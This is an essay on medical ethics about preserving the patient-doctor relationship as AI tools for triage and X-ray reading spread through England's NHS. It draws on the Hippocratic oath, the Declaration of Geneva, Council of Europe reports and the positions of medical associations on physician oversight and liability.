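# Preserving the patient-doctor relationship when AI supports medical diagnosis in public health systems

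## The patient-doctor relationship and where AI enters diagnosis

In the patient-doctor relationship, a vulnerable patient relies on a doctor who knows more and has accepted duties towards that patient. The relationship is older than any health service, and much of medical ethics and law consists of working out what those duties are.

Publicly funded health services have begun to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into the patient-doctor relationship. In England, about half of the trusts that run hospitals for the National Health Service (NHS) use software to analyse chest X-rays, and the NHS is adding a tool to its phone app that asks patients about their symptoms and directs them to a service. Most uses of this kind are AI-assisted diagnosis, in which the software's output influences a conclusion that a clinician reaches or approves. In autonomous diagnosis, software issues the diagnosis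 and no clinician reviews the individual case. Both can occur in a public health system, which here means a system of publicly funded care.

### What the relationship consists of

Someone who is ill needs help they cannot give themselves. To get it, they have to undress, admit to things they would rather hide and submit to tests they do not understand. Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher, built his account of medicine on this vulnerability. As Olivieri explains in *Recta Ratio Agibilium in a medical context* (2018), Pellegrino saw the patient as relatively powerless in an unequal relationship, and thought this inequality gives every doctor a moral obligation as well as a technical one. He called illness an "ontological assault", meaning that it attacks a person's freedom and identity as well as the body. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) uses the phrase when applying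 his thought to AI.

Patients are also at a disadvantage because they know less about medicine than their doctors. A patient who hears that an X-ray is clear cannot tell whether the doctor read it carefully. The patient has to trust the doctor, and whether that trust is reasonable depends on things the patient mostly cannot see, such as the doctor's training and the regulator's power to end the doctor's career. The Council of Europe's *Report on the application of artificial intelligence in healthcare and its impact* (2024) similarly says that patients' trust rests on the trustworthiness of professional standards and ethics. But in an earlier report for the Council of Europe, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found it unclear whether the people who develop and sell medical AI would have to meet the professional standards that bind doctors.

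Confidentiality makes it safe to tell a doctor the truth, but developers of diagnostic software need patient records in bulk. The 2024 report cites a deal in which a hospital gave a company access to more than a million patient files without properly informing the patients. The patients' identities had been replaced by codes, but the deal still broke data protection law.

The doctor also owes the patient loyalty, which means putting the patient's interest before the doctor's own and the hospital's. Lawyers call this a fiduciary duty. The two should share decisions, because the doctor can explain what a biopsy involves but needs the patient to say how much they dread one.

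In *Emergent challenges in the doctor-patient relationship*, a chapter of his Council of Europe report, Mittelstadt argues that patients are still vulnerable because they seek help when they are ill. This vulnerability creates duties towards them, whether the expertise comes from a doctor, a database or a device. He is answering the objection that this account describes a patient of fifty years ago, and that people now look everything up before they see a doctor. He grants that patients have more power than they had, but he worries that the duties are being spread out. If a radiologist, a hospital and a software company each hold a share of them, the patient may find that nobody in particular is answerable.

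### The healing relationship and the four models

Pellegrino wrote that the purpose of the "healing relationship" between patient and doctor was the good of the patient, which he divided into four parts. The most important is whatever the patient takes to be the ultimate good in life. Next come the patient's standing as a person who can reason and choose, the patient's own view of what would be good in the present situation, and finally biomedical good, the repair of the body. Software that reads an X-ray contributes directly only to biomedical good. It still matters to the relationship, because Pellegrino's ranking is less convincing for diagnosis than for treatment. A patient with an undetected tumour makes choices without knowing about it, and a doctor who misses it, however kind, has failed the patient in all four parts.

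A separate dispute concerns how much say the patient should have. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), Emanuel and Emanuel sorted the positions into four ideal types.

| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's part | What the patient's autonomy amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | Guardian who determines what is best | Assent to the doctor's choice, now or later |
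| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | Technical expert who supplies facts and carries out the patient's choice | Control over care |
| Interpretive | Half-formed and sometimes in conflict | Counsellor who helps the patient work out what they want | Self-understanding |
| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Teacher or friend who argues for a course of action | Moral self-development |

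They applied the models to the case of a 43-year-old woman, recently divorced and newly back at work, with a 3.5-centimetre breast cancer that has not reached the lymph nodes. The paternalistic doctor tells her that removing the lump (lumpectomy) and irradiating the breast is the better option, has already asked a radiation specialist to see her, and presses her to have chemotherapy as well. The informative doctor makes no recommendation but tells her that ten-year survival is about 80% with either mastectomy or lumpectomy plus radiation, and that lumpectomy alone carries a 30% to 40% chance of recurrence in the breast. The interpretive doctor hears that she wants to fight the cancer and also to get on with her life, and suggests that radiation without chemotherapy fits both wishes. The deliberative doctor argues that she should have radiation and join a chemotherapy trial, partly for the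 quality of care and partly because she has benefited from earlier women doing the same.

Emanuel and Emanuel preferred the deliberative model. Their main objection to the informative model, which they thought dominant in law and bioethics, was that people often do not know what they want. On their view, autonomy includes the ability to revise one's desires, and that usually takes a conversation. Critics answer that doctors have no special knowledge of how to live, and Emanuel and Emanuel conceded that a deliberative doctor may lapse into paternalism. Mittelstadt raises a legal difficulty in the Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship*. The Oviedo Convention, the 1997 European treaty on human rights and biomedicine, requires informed consent (a patient's free agreement to an intervention after receiving the relevant information). The official commentary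 asks for consent without pressure from anyone, and a doctor who sets out to persuade a patient is applying pressure. That seems a strict reading, since a patient can hear a reasoned recommendation and turn it down. Emanuel and Emanuel also made exceptions to their preference, accepting paternalism in an emergency and the informative model at a walk-in centre where doctor and patient will not meet again.

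AI could push consultations back towards paternalism. Sauerbrei, Kerasidou and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship*, reviewed 45 papers and described the danger of a tool that ranks options without regard to what the patient wants. Their example is IBM's Watson, which ranked cancer treatments by disease-free survival, though a particular patient might care more about something else. They searched the literature in April 2021 and found very little concrete evidence of effects on the relationship, so this is mostly argument. The problem is less visible in diagnostic software, where someone has to set the score above which a scan counts as suspicious, and that setting determines the balance between missed cancers and false alarms for every patient.

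### Where AI enters a diagnosis

Diagnosis, for example of a persistent cough, normally starts with a history, followed by an examination, tests and an interpretation of the results, and then an explanation and a decision about what to do.

This patient may use software before speaking to anyone. The triage tool in the NHS App asks about symptoms and adapts its questions to the answers. It then either directs the patient to a general practitioner (GP), a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care advice, or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. According to NHS England's July 2026 announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, the tool should reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and all app users by April 2028.

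The published evidence is thin. At the one Sussex practice that ran the initial trial, the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%, but this doesn't show whether patients ended up in the right place. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reported that health leaders were questioning the evidence base. UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* reports a warning from Dennis Reed of the campaign group Silver Voices that people in pain or confusion might misreport their symptoms. It also reports that clinicians review all of the tool's advice during the trial and can override it. Without that review, a tool that sent the coughing patient to a pharmacy would have made the first diagnostic judgement by itself, that the cough was probably nothing serious.

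Software is also entering the GP consultation, where the doctor takes a history and listens to the patient's chest. NHS England is introducing programs that record consultations and draft clinical summaries, beginning with outpatient hospital appointments. Other systems use patient records to suggest diagnoses or estimate risks, so an omission in the notes can affect the result. Mittelstadt also saw a danger that software standing between doctor and patient would encourage both to discuss health only in terms a machine can process. A remark such as "It feels different from my usual cough" is useful to a GP but could easily be lost this way.

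The GP orders a chest X-ray at a public hospital. Software can then sort referrals by urgency and help make the images. For example, 54% of compatible NHS magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners run software that builds a good image from less data, and services with such technology carry out 14% more scans on average, according to News Anyway's *NHS adds 125 CT and MRI scanners to deliver a million more* (2026). Every later reading depends on the images, although making them is not diagnosis.

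AI is most prominent in interpretation. Developers typically take a large set of images with known findings and adjust the internal parameters of a neural network, often millions of them, until its outputs match those findings. The network can then score images it has never processed before. Neither the radiologist nor, in many cases, the developer can follow how it gets from image to score. Hospitals use the scores in several ways:

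- To sort a queue, so that a radiologist sees the most worrying images first.
- To flag a particular spot. Doctors at Guy's and St Thomas' in London are piloting software that marks the lumps on lung scans most likely to be cancerous, before a robotic camera guides the biopsy, as NHS England's *NHS launches trailblazing AI and robot pilot to spot lung cancer sooner* describes.
- To act as a second reader, whose result the radiologist can compare with their own. England is testing AI assistance with breast screening images in a £10 million trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial and warned that it would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

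In England's chest X-ray programme, AI tools both sort X-rays and provide a second reading. Ministers call the tools a "second pair of eyes", while Mondaq's *AI-assisted Lung Cancer Diagnosis To Be Rolled Out Across NHS By 2029* describes their purpose as moving X-rays with danger signs up the queue for human review. According to the UK government's June 2026 announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, NHS staff take over 7 million chest X-rays a year, half of England's trusts already have the tools, and £20 million will extend them to every trust by 2029. Ministers credit the tools with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for more than 4 million patients.

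They also cite early data that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight before. Quinn reports in *AI rollout in NHS to increase in bid to speed up cancer* that the data came from 25 trusts. But the eight days applied to "the most complex cases", and the announcement does not make clear whether the four days describe the same kind of case. Speed matters a great deal to someone waiting to hear about a shadow on the lung, but it is different from accuracy, and the announcement gives no figures for cancers found or missed.

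In the case of the patient with the cough, the software marks the X-ray as normal, and a radiologist who has never met the patient must decide whether to agree. The mark may already have delayed this review, because the hospital moved more suspicious images ahead. The radiologist can sign off the X-ray, study it again, look for an older one to compare, or recommend a computed tomography (CT) scan, which shows far more detail. If the software is right, a CT scan exposes the patient to unnecessary radiation and worry and takes a slot that someone else needed. If the software is wrong and the radiologist goes along with it, the patient gets a reassuring letter while a cancer goes undiagnosed. Most X-rays that competent software marks as normal will be normal, which makes it hard for radiologists to keep looking for the exceptions.

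In *AI will never replace doctors*, Ian Murray, writing as the minister for digital government, promised that trained clinicians would still make every diagnostic decision. Under the World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop rule, a licensed physician reviews AI outputs and has final authority before they shape care. Both leave the diagnostic decision about this X-ray with the radiologist. But the patient will probably hear the result from the GP, who did not read the X-ray and may not know that software was involved. If the cough continues, the GP has to decide how much weight to give a normal X-ray against everything else they know about the patient.

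### What a public system changes

In a public system the purchase of diagnostic AI is partly a political decision. Ministers have set a date by which every trust in England will have the chest X-ray tools, so patients have no say in whether their hospital buys them and radiologists have little. Emanuel and Emanuel defended the deliberative model partly because patients can pick doctors whose values suit them, such as an obstetrician who orders few prenatal tests or one who orders many. That defence weakens where patients cannot easily change provider. Even patients who can move to another hospital because they distrust its AI may find the same product at the next one.

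The waiting list for treatment in England rose to 7.38 million in September 2026, COVER reported in *NHS wait list sees third consecutive monthly increase* (2026). NHS England pointed out in *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* that almost 66% of patients on the list had waited less than 18 weeks, the highest proportion since September 2021. Tests are a bottleneck. At the end of July, 1,915,300 patients were waiting for one of 15 key tests, according to News Anyway, and 23.1% of them had waited six weeks or more. The standard for waits that long is 1%, which the NHS last met in November 2013.

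Because of queues, many patients would wait longer for a reading without software than for one with it, and delay itself does harm. People with the same need also have the same claim on the service, so it is hard to justify providing a useful tool in half of the trusts and not in the rest. A national rollout would remove that inequality, but it would also spread any fault in a widely used product across the country.

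An NHS radiologist serves both the patient whose X-ray is on the screen and a health service with other patients waiting, and their interests can conflict over a single CT slot. Emanuel and Emanuel mentioned but rejected a fifth model, the instrumental model, in which the doctor uses the patient for some outside goal. Their example was the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which American researchers left black men untreated to study the disease. Mittelstadt suggests that a milder form of this could return if health services adopt AI for efficiency or savings rather than for the good of the patient.

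The warning is fair, but the line is harder to draw in a public system than he implies. Sauerbrei and colleagues report a fear that managers will use the time AI saves to push more patients through instead of giving each one longer. According to NHS England, this happened in a pilot at St George's Hospital in London, where note-taking software saved emergency clinicians an average of 47 minutes a shift, enough for each to see one more patient. It is doubtful that this counts as using patients for the good of the institution, because the extra patient was also ill and waiting. If the patient already in the room lost anything, it was a longer conversation.

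### The Council of Europe's 2024 report

The Council of Europe's 2024 report is the fullest official treatment of the subject. A seven-member group, chaired by Joni Komulainen of Finland and including a member from the World Health Organization, drafted it between October 2022 and March 2024. The group wrote "patient-doctor" throughout, instead of the usual "doctor-patient", to emphasize that the relationship puts patients first. The change reflects a view that medicine has moved from an outdated paternalism towards the deliberative model.

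The report has four themes, each tied to an article of the Oviedo Convention. Under autonomy (Article 5), the group worried that consent would become meaningless if care without AI were hard to find, or if clinicians had handed over so many tasks to AI that they could no longer work without it. The group wanted patients to know when they are dealing with AI and, where possible, to be able to get a second opinion without it. The theme of professional standards (Article 4) covers the division of responsibility between developers and clinicians, and deskilling, the loss of a clinician's unaided ability through reliance on a tool. It also covers professional oversight, the review of AI output by a qualified clinician who has the authority to reject it. In the coughing patient's case, the radiologist can use that authority only if they have enough time.

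On health data (Article 10), the group asked for patients to have real control over what AI systems collect, including protection from automatic decisions that significantly affect them. The most concrete warnings concerned equitable access to care (Article 3). One was of a two-tier service in which the wealthy see doctors and everyone else gets a chatbot. Another came from the United States, where a widely used algorithm treated past spending on patients as a measure of their need. Because the health system had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill black patients were. Researchers estimated that this cut the number of black patients who received extra care by more than half.

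The report's advice is not binding on any health service, and the report acknowledged that AI's effects on the patient-doctor relationship had yet to be seen. Parts of it soon became outdated. For example, it contrasted doctors with AI systems that "do not ask questions", but less than two years later NHS England announced a national tool designed to ask them.

They also wanted health services to ensure that apps prescribed by doctors do not act as gatekeepers to care. Doctors do not prescribe the NHS App, but its triage tool can steer a patient away from a GP. James Murray, then health secretary, defended this in an interview that LBC reported in *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app*, arguing that some people do not need an appointment and that those who use the app free capacity for those who would rather call. NHS England has said that patients can still contact their practice in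 the traditional ways. The extent to which the tool acts as a gatekeeper will depend on how long callers have to wait.

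## What the Hippocratic oath and the Declaration of Geneva require

Doctors have set out their duties to patients in oaths since ancient Greece, and writers on medical AI often appeal to them. The two best known are the Hippocratic oath and the Declaration of Geneva, a modern physician's pledge that the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, first adopted in 1948. Neither mentions software, so readers have to infer any rule about diagnostic AI.

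### The ancient oath

Hippocrates probably did not write the oath named after him. One disputed theory is that a group of Pythagorean doctors wrote it in the fourth century BC. Few doctors in antiquity seem to have known it, and it became famous in the Middle Ages and the Renaissance.

In the translation on UMKC's *Hippocratic Oath* page, much of the text concerns teachers. The new doctor swears by Apollo and other gods to treat his teacher as a parent, to support him if he needs it and to teach the teacher's sons without a fee. He also promises to pass on his knowledge to students who have sworn the oath, "but to no others".

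He then promises to prescribe regimens that benefit his patients, according to his "ability and judgement", and to do them no harm or injustice. He will not supply a lethal drug or a pessary to cause an abortion, and he will leave surgery to those trained in it. He will enter homes only to help the sick, and will seduce nobody there. He will keep secret whatever he sees or hears of his patients' lives that "ought not to be spoken of outside".

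The Hippocratic oath does not require doctors to ask for a patient's consent or to tell the patient the truth. It relies on the doctor's own judgement of what benefits the patient. A doctor who believed it kinder to hide a cancer from a patient could therefore do so without breaking the oath. A doctor who had sworn only this oath could also use AI without telling anyone.

In the Hippocratic oath, doctors promise to benefit the patient and then to do no harm. The oath does not contain the line "First, do no harm", though many people believe it does. Suskind (2025), in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, recalls her son reciting the line at a medical school ceremony and describes it as words that doctors have spoken for centuries. *Ethical Challenges of Medicine and Health on the Internet* (2001) quotes it in Latin and attributes it to the oath. The advice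 to help, or at least to do no harm, comes from the *Epidemics*, another work traditionally attributed to Hippocrates.

The wording does not always put avoiding harm first, so a doctor is free to weigh a risk of harm against a likely benefit, as doctors do with every test. Otherwise, a doctor could hardly order a CT scan or use any software that sometimes makes mistakes.

### The Declaration of Geneva from 1948 to 2017

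The World Medical Association (WMA) adopted the *Declaration of Geneva* in 1948, a year after its own foundation, in response to the crimes of doctors in Nazi Germany. According to BioEdge's comparison of the old and new wording, doctors in 1948 promised to respect human life "from the time of conception", to treat colleagues as brothers and never to use their knowledge "contrary to the laws of humanity". The WMA amended the Declaration in 1968, 1983 and 1994, made editorial revisions in 2005 and 2006, and amended it more extensively in October 2017. The current version does not mention conception, and it refers to human rights and civil liberties instead of the laws of humanity.

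Parsa-Parsi (2017), who chaired the group that drafted the most recent changes, explains them in *The Revised Declaration of Geneva*. The group compared the Declaration with the WMA's other ethical documents, such as its rules for research on human subjects, and found that the most notable difference was that the Declaration did not explicitly recognise patient autonomy. The group added a promise to respect "the autonomy and dignity of my patient" and moved the promises about patients towards the beginning. It also added references to good medical practice, sharing knowledge and the doctor's own health. The work took nearly two years and included a three-week public consultation.

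For almost seventy years, a doctor could have followed the Declaration of Geneva exactly while overruling patients for their own good. But the World Medical Association tells doctors to read the pledge alongside more detailed policies, especially the International Code of Medical Ethics.

### What the clauses imply for a doctor using diagnostic AI

Each clause has consequences for AI only if the reader adds a step of reasoning, and some of these steps are safer than others.

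The doctor promises that the patient's health and well-being "will be my first consideration". This implies fairly directly that a doctor's reasons for relying on software, or for rejecting it, must concern the patient. A radiologist breaks this promise by accepting a "normal" mark on an X-ray because the hospital wants the queue cleared, or by ignoring a good tool out of professional pride. The word "first" still leaves some room to consider the needs of other patients.

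The Declaration of Geneva requires doctors to respect patients' autonomy and dignity but does not say what respect involves. It does not contain the words "consent" or "information", so a duty to tell patients about AI needs further argument, mostly from the law of consent. A duty to find out what the patient wants before acting on a recommendation is easier to infer, because the software may have been designed around someone else's priorities. Montanari Vergallo, Campanozzi and colleagues (2025), in *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?*, discuss an algorithm that predicts how long seriously ill patients will live and identifies those who should stay at home instead of going into hospital. If the cost of a hospital bed has secretly influenced the prediction, a doctor who passes it on without question is helping to treat the patient as an expense. *Beyond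 Algorithmic Oversight* argues that software lacks the moral sensitivity to protect a patient's dignity, so the clinician has to protect it in conversation with the patient.

In the Declaration of Geneva, the doctor promises to respect "the secrets that are confided in me", even after the patient's death. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a public chatbot clearly risks breaking this promise. The risk is less obvious with scans. The Council of Europe cites a study in which AI systems predicted patients' age, ethnicity and insurance status from chest X-rays, and no patient confides those things by having an X-ray. The Hippocratic oath fits this problem better because it covers whatever the doctor sees or hears. The Declaration's mention of death also matters more now, because a company may keep scans for training long after the patients have died. But hospitals usually make the agreements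 with such companies, and a doctor's personal promise does not bind the hospital.

Doctors also promise to practise "with conscience and dignity" and in accordance with good medical practice. Parsa-Parsi writes that "good medical practice" was meant to refer to the standards that patients and other doctors expect. Those standards surely include some evidence that a tool works. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosis and prediction. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, cites a review of 62 models that found none fit for clinical use. Developers built, tested and deployed one system within four weeks, and sixteen hospitals were soon using it to screen 1,300 patients a day. Doctors at those hospitals had good reason to ask whether it worked. Conscience also seems to require that doctors have their own reasons for their decisions. As *Algorithmic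 Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* points out, clinicians are expected to justify their decisions as well as to get results, and "the software marked it as normal" is a weak justification if the doctor knows nothing about how often the software is wrong.

Doctors promise to share medical knowledge for the benefit of the patient and "the advancement of healthcare". Parsa-Parsi describes the purpose of this promise as having doctors teach the next generation, which is too narrow to cover giving patient records to AI developers. Records are also different from knowledge, and the promise of confidentiality still protects them. The promise to share knowledge does suggest that a doctor who notices software repeatedly missing a certain kind of tumour should tell colleagues and the hospital.

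Finally, doctors promise to look after their own "health, well-being, and abilities" to give the best care. The drafters were thinking of workload and stress, but the word "abilities" also covers deskilling. A radiologist who can no longer read an X-ray unaided has lost an ability that patients depend on when the software fails. The clause is weak because it makes doctors responsible for something their employers largely control. Radiologists cannot keep up their skills if the hospital's schedule leaves no time to read images without help.

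### Why the duty stays with the doctor

The Declaration ends with the doctor making these promises "solemnly, freely, and upon my honour". This wording suggests that the doctor remains responsible even when AI supports the diagnosis.

A person can promise freely only if they are able to refuse, and can promise on their honour only if they have a reputation they would mind losing. Doctors who swore the Hippocratic oath also asked for disgrace if they broke it. Chest X-ray software cannot refuse the job and has no honour to lose. If a developer programmed it to display the oath, nobody would have made a promise. Installing the software therefore gives the patient no new promise. The doctor's existing promise still applies, because it was to pursue the patient's good by whatever method the doctor uses.

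The American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society took a similar position in a framework published in August 2026. They expect individual tasks to change while the physician's responsibilities "remain remarkably stable", according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

The argument is sound and shows that software cannot take over the duty, but it does not show that a doctor must look at every image, because people can keep promises by relying on dependable help. GPs do not recount the cells in a blood sample after a laboratory machine has counted them, though they are answerable for relying on the count. The argument also does not rule out duties for the managers who buy software and the engineers who build it, since they can also make promises. If no doctor has accepted the patient, as may happen in autonomous diagnosis,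 there is no promise to preserve.

It would also be unfair to hold a radiologist to a promise they had no power to keep. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* warns that clinicians could lose authority over decisions while remaining legally and morally responsible for the results.

### Four objections

Oaths have little legal force, and doctors do not all swear the same one. In 2017, 19 of 27 British medical schools required an oath, compared with half of schools in 1997, according to *Use of the Hippocratic or other professional oaths in UK medical schools*. Yet *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023* found that 85% of the British public believe their doctors have taken the Hippocratic oath. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, neither requires an oath nor records who has taken one. *Medical oath* (Rheinsberg, Parsa-Parsi and colleagues, 2017), a survey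 of the WMA's member associations, found that doctors rarely use the Declaration of Geneva as an oath. According to the survey's figures, reported in *Call for amendment of Declaration of Geneva of the World Medical Association* (Fagan, Maswime and Shrime, 2024), the Declaration had no legal force in 23 of 37 countries, was binding under professional rules in six, and was binding under general law in two.

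A doctor's duty does not come from a graduation ceremony, since a GP who trained at one of the eight British schools without an oath owes patients the same as any other GP. Oaths vary in wording but largely agree on the essentials. Gamble (2019) describes an early survey in which 64 North American medical schools supplied the text of their oaths. All 64 covered confidentiality, 63 the welfare of patients and 58 avoiding injury. The argument about promises therefore does not depend on the ceremony. People take on the duties when they accept the role of doctor and let patients rely on them, and software cannot accept a role or swear an oath.

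The American ethicist Robert Veatch objected to doctors writing their own ethics. In lectures at the University of Edinburgh, which the Gifford Archives' *Hippocratic, Religious and Secular Medical Ethics* (2008) summarizes, he called the Hippocratic oath "bizarre" and sometimes offensive. It makes the doctor the judge of what benefits the patient, requires no consent and contains no duty to the poor. His deeper objection was to any professional code, because knowing how to treat pneumonia gives a doctor no special knowledge of right and wrong, and patients cannot belong to the profession whose rules govern their care. He thought medical ethics should rest on a common morality open to everyone and, according to the Gifford Archives, took the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one model.

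The 2017 revision of the Declaration of Geneva partly answers Veatch's criticism by promising to respect autonomy and including a public consultation, although national medical associations still took the final vote. Ethics that grows out of practice also has some merit. America's review, *Hippocratic, Religious, and Secular Medical Ethics*, criticizes Veatch for neglecting the virtues a good doctor needs and for viewing a chaotic health system from too great a distance. *What moral weight should patient-led demand have in clinical decisions* concedes that professions sometimes use their own morality to protect themselves from criticism, but observes that disciplinary hearings rely on professional codes where the law is absent or unclear.

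Veatch's objection is especially a problem for claims about AI. A rule that a doctor must approve every diagnosis protects doctors' jobs and status as well as patients, so doctors' organizations would have a motive to support it even if it did patients no good. Their support is therefore weak evidence for the rule. The rule needs reasons that a patient could accept, such as fewer missed cancers or someone to hold to account.

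A more radical objection is that if software is better at finding tumours, a doctor who has sworn to benefit the patient may be required by that oath to use it, or even to defer to it. Montanari Vergallo and colleagues accept part of this. They write that where strong clinical evidence shows AI outperforming people at a specific task, using it for well-defined decisions may be fully justified, and that leaving those decisions to people could lead to deaths. A viewpoint published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 went further. According to TechTarget, it predicted that in the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone would probably do better than doctors, with or without AI. The prediction may be right, even though two of its writers, the chief executive Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla, have a commercial interest in it.

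Suppose that when a radiologist and the software disagree about an X-ray, the software is right three times out of four. A radiologist who always overrules it will then make three mistakes for every one they prevent. Overruling helps patients only if the radiologist can tell which disagreements are the exceptions. Only evidence, not an oath, can show whether doctors can do this. If they cannot, a doctor who overrules the software on a hunch is putting their own judgement ahead of the patient's health, which the Declaration forbids. The oath therefore gives the doctor a duty to the patient, and a right to make the final decision only where that serves the patient. The doctor would still have to judge whether the evidence for the software applies to this patient, and to discuss with the patient what to do next.

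The Declaration is also difficult to apply in a public health service, because it concerns one doctor and one patient. Fagan and colleagues argue that it assumes there are enough resources for everybody and implies that patients should be treated first come, first served. Doctors promise to let no consideration of age, disease, social standing or "any other factor" come between their duty and their patient, yet doctors who allocate ventilators or transplant organs have to consider some of these factors. Fagan and colleagues want an amendment that recognizes duties to society and gives guidance on setting priorities. They also note that the Declaration places no responsibility on the managers and governments who distribute the money.

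Their reading is rather strict, since a doctor who sees the sicker patient first has not wronged the other one. But the difficulty is real, and AI makes it worse. When software sorts a hospital's X-rays by urgency, it may move the patient with the persistent cough down the queue before any radiologist is responsible for the case. Managers chose the software and engineers decided how it scores images, but none of them has promised this patient anything. It would be better for the health service to set the order of priority openly and let the radiologist argue that a particular patient should not wait.

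### Oaths for developers and for AI

Perhaps engineers and managers should also take an oath if they now make decisions that affect diagnosis. *Ethical Challenges of Medicine and Health on the Internet* cites a survey that had already found 15 or 16 oaths for scientists or engineers, either proposed or in use. Recent proposals differ mainly in who would take the oath and what would happen to anyone who broke it.

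In April 2026, *Hippocratic Oath in an Age of AI* (Polevikov and Vadia, 2026) proposed a "modern Hippocratic oath" of 22 promises for clinicians. Doctors would promise, among other things, to use only AI backed by independent real-world evidence, to report failures and near-misses, and to maintain their own skills. These promises are sensible, but doctors would also promise to use AI only "if its methods are fully understood". Because neural networks are so opaque, a doctor who took this promise literally would have to give up most of the image-reading software now in use.

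The oath also oddly places the burden on doctors. They would swear as people who hold "ultimate authority over AI", though a radiologist in a public hospital seldom chooses the software. They would also promise to demand accountability from developers, who would promise nothing themselves. Polevikov and Vadia have both founded AI companies, and Vadia is also a physician. They leave it to the medical community to adopt the oath and name nobody to enforce it. Sensible Medicine's *A Hippocratic Oath for 2026*, a July draft for doctors, is much less demanding, and doctors could keep to it. They would promise to rigorously appraise the information behind their recommendations, whether it comes from articles, guidelines or decision support tools, and to take responsibility for the consequences.

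Other proposals address the people who make and install the software. Mayo Clinic Platform (2023) wrote a "Digital Hippocratic Oath" for itself, which leaves the organization to judge its own conduct. Bracey, Ainsworth and colleagues, in *The 'Hippocratic Oath' for AI based clinical decision support systems* (2026), offer developers and health services a framework developed from a workshop. They expect it to make the systems safer and to "maximise" their uptake by health professionals. The second aim fits the name poorly, because an oath to protect patients should sometimes lead a developer to advise against using the product.

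Sharma, a law professor, has the most developed proposal for enforcement. She would require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI. They would need standardized training, have to follow binding technical and ethical standards, and could lose their livelihood if their work fell below a minimum standard. Basic errors in a tool for life-or-death decisions would count as malpractice. She argues that engineers currently do what profit-seeking companies tell them, and that belonging to a profession would give them the standing to refuse.

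The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that a professional standard suits AI engineers, because the field is young and has not agreed on what good work looks like. Sharma replies that a field comes to agree by forming a profession. She may be right in the long run, but a licensing body could not discipline anyone for breaking standards that do not yet exist. Her plan to let engineers police themselves is also open to the objection Veatch raised about doctors. Engineers never meet the people whose scans their software reads. They can owe those people careful work but cannot ask what matters to them, so an engineer's oath would not replace the doctor's.

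Some writers want to hold AI itself to the oath. Coiera (2017), in *First compute no harm*, wrote that since the oath guides clinicians to do no harm, "we must surely expect the same" of medical AI. Software cannot make promises, so this only works as a demand for safe products, which is a job for regulators. Coiera did call for new regulations, and Abu Dhabi's health department published an example in October 2026. According to Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026), its framework sets out how AI systems might eventually be authorized to do work that now requires a licensed clinician. The department would test a system's competence at each clinical activity, ask for stronger evidence as the range of activities grew, and require physician oversight throughout. It has not yet decided which activities a system could perform or what standard it would have to meet.

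## Arguments for keeping a doctor responsible for the diagnosis

Medical associations agree that a doctor should make the final diagnosis. They have said less about why, and they disagree about who should be liable when the diagnosis is wrong.

### What the medical associations want

The WMA (2025) statement on AI requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs and have final authority over them. This physician-in-the-loop rule is stricter than the common idea of a "human in the loop" because the reviewer cannot be just anyone who uses the software. If a team treats the patient, the physician should consult the other professionals but remains ultimately responsible. The statement adds that final responsibility for the diagnosis "must always lie with the physician".

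In the same statement, the WMA asks for liability to be "shared and proportional", with developers, healthcare organisations and physicians each bearing a share that reflects what they did. It also accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, provided a human is accountable. It does not say which tasks, and it is hard to see how AI could perform any of them independently if a physician has to review every output first.

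In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) voted to seek laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous AI, including diagnostic tools, to fit into a physician-led team and work "at the direction of the treating physician" (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). This requirement is looser than the WMA's rule, because a doctor can direct the use of a test without reviewing each result. In its press release, the AMA described AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. In November, it called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). Hospitals that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors.

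The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, says in *Deployment of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024) that an organisation adopting an AI system is responsible for errors arising from its use, possibly together with the company that developed it. It adds that a doctor cannot be liable for "the default of the machine". Yet European doctors also want to keep their autonomy and be responsible for the final decision.

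Doctors can keep responsibility for a diagnosis while others share the liability, if the two are different things, even though a sceptic could say that doctors want authority without the consequences. A radiologist may have to explain a missed cancer, and face the regulator if they were careless, while the hospital or the manufacturer pays some of the damages. The WMA blurs the distinction between responsibility and liability by using "accountability" both for what always lies with the physician and for what everyone should share. The CPME's position is harder to defend because a doctor who makes the final decision has the chance to reject the output, so few errors are caused by the machine alone.

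### Someone who can answer for the decision

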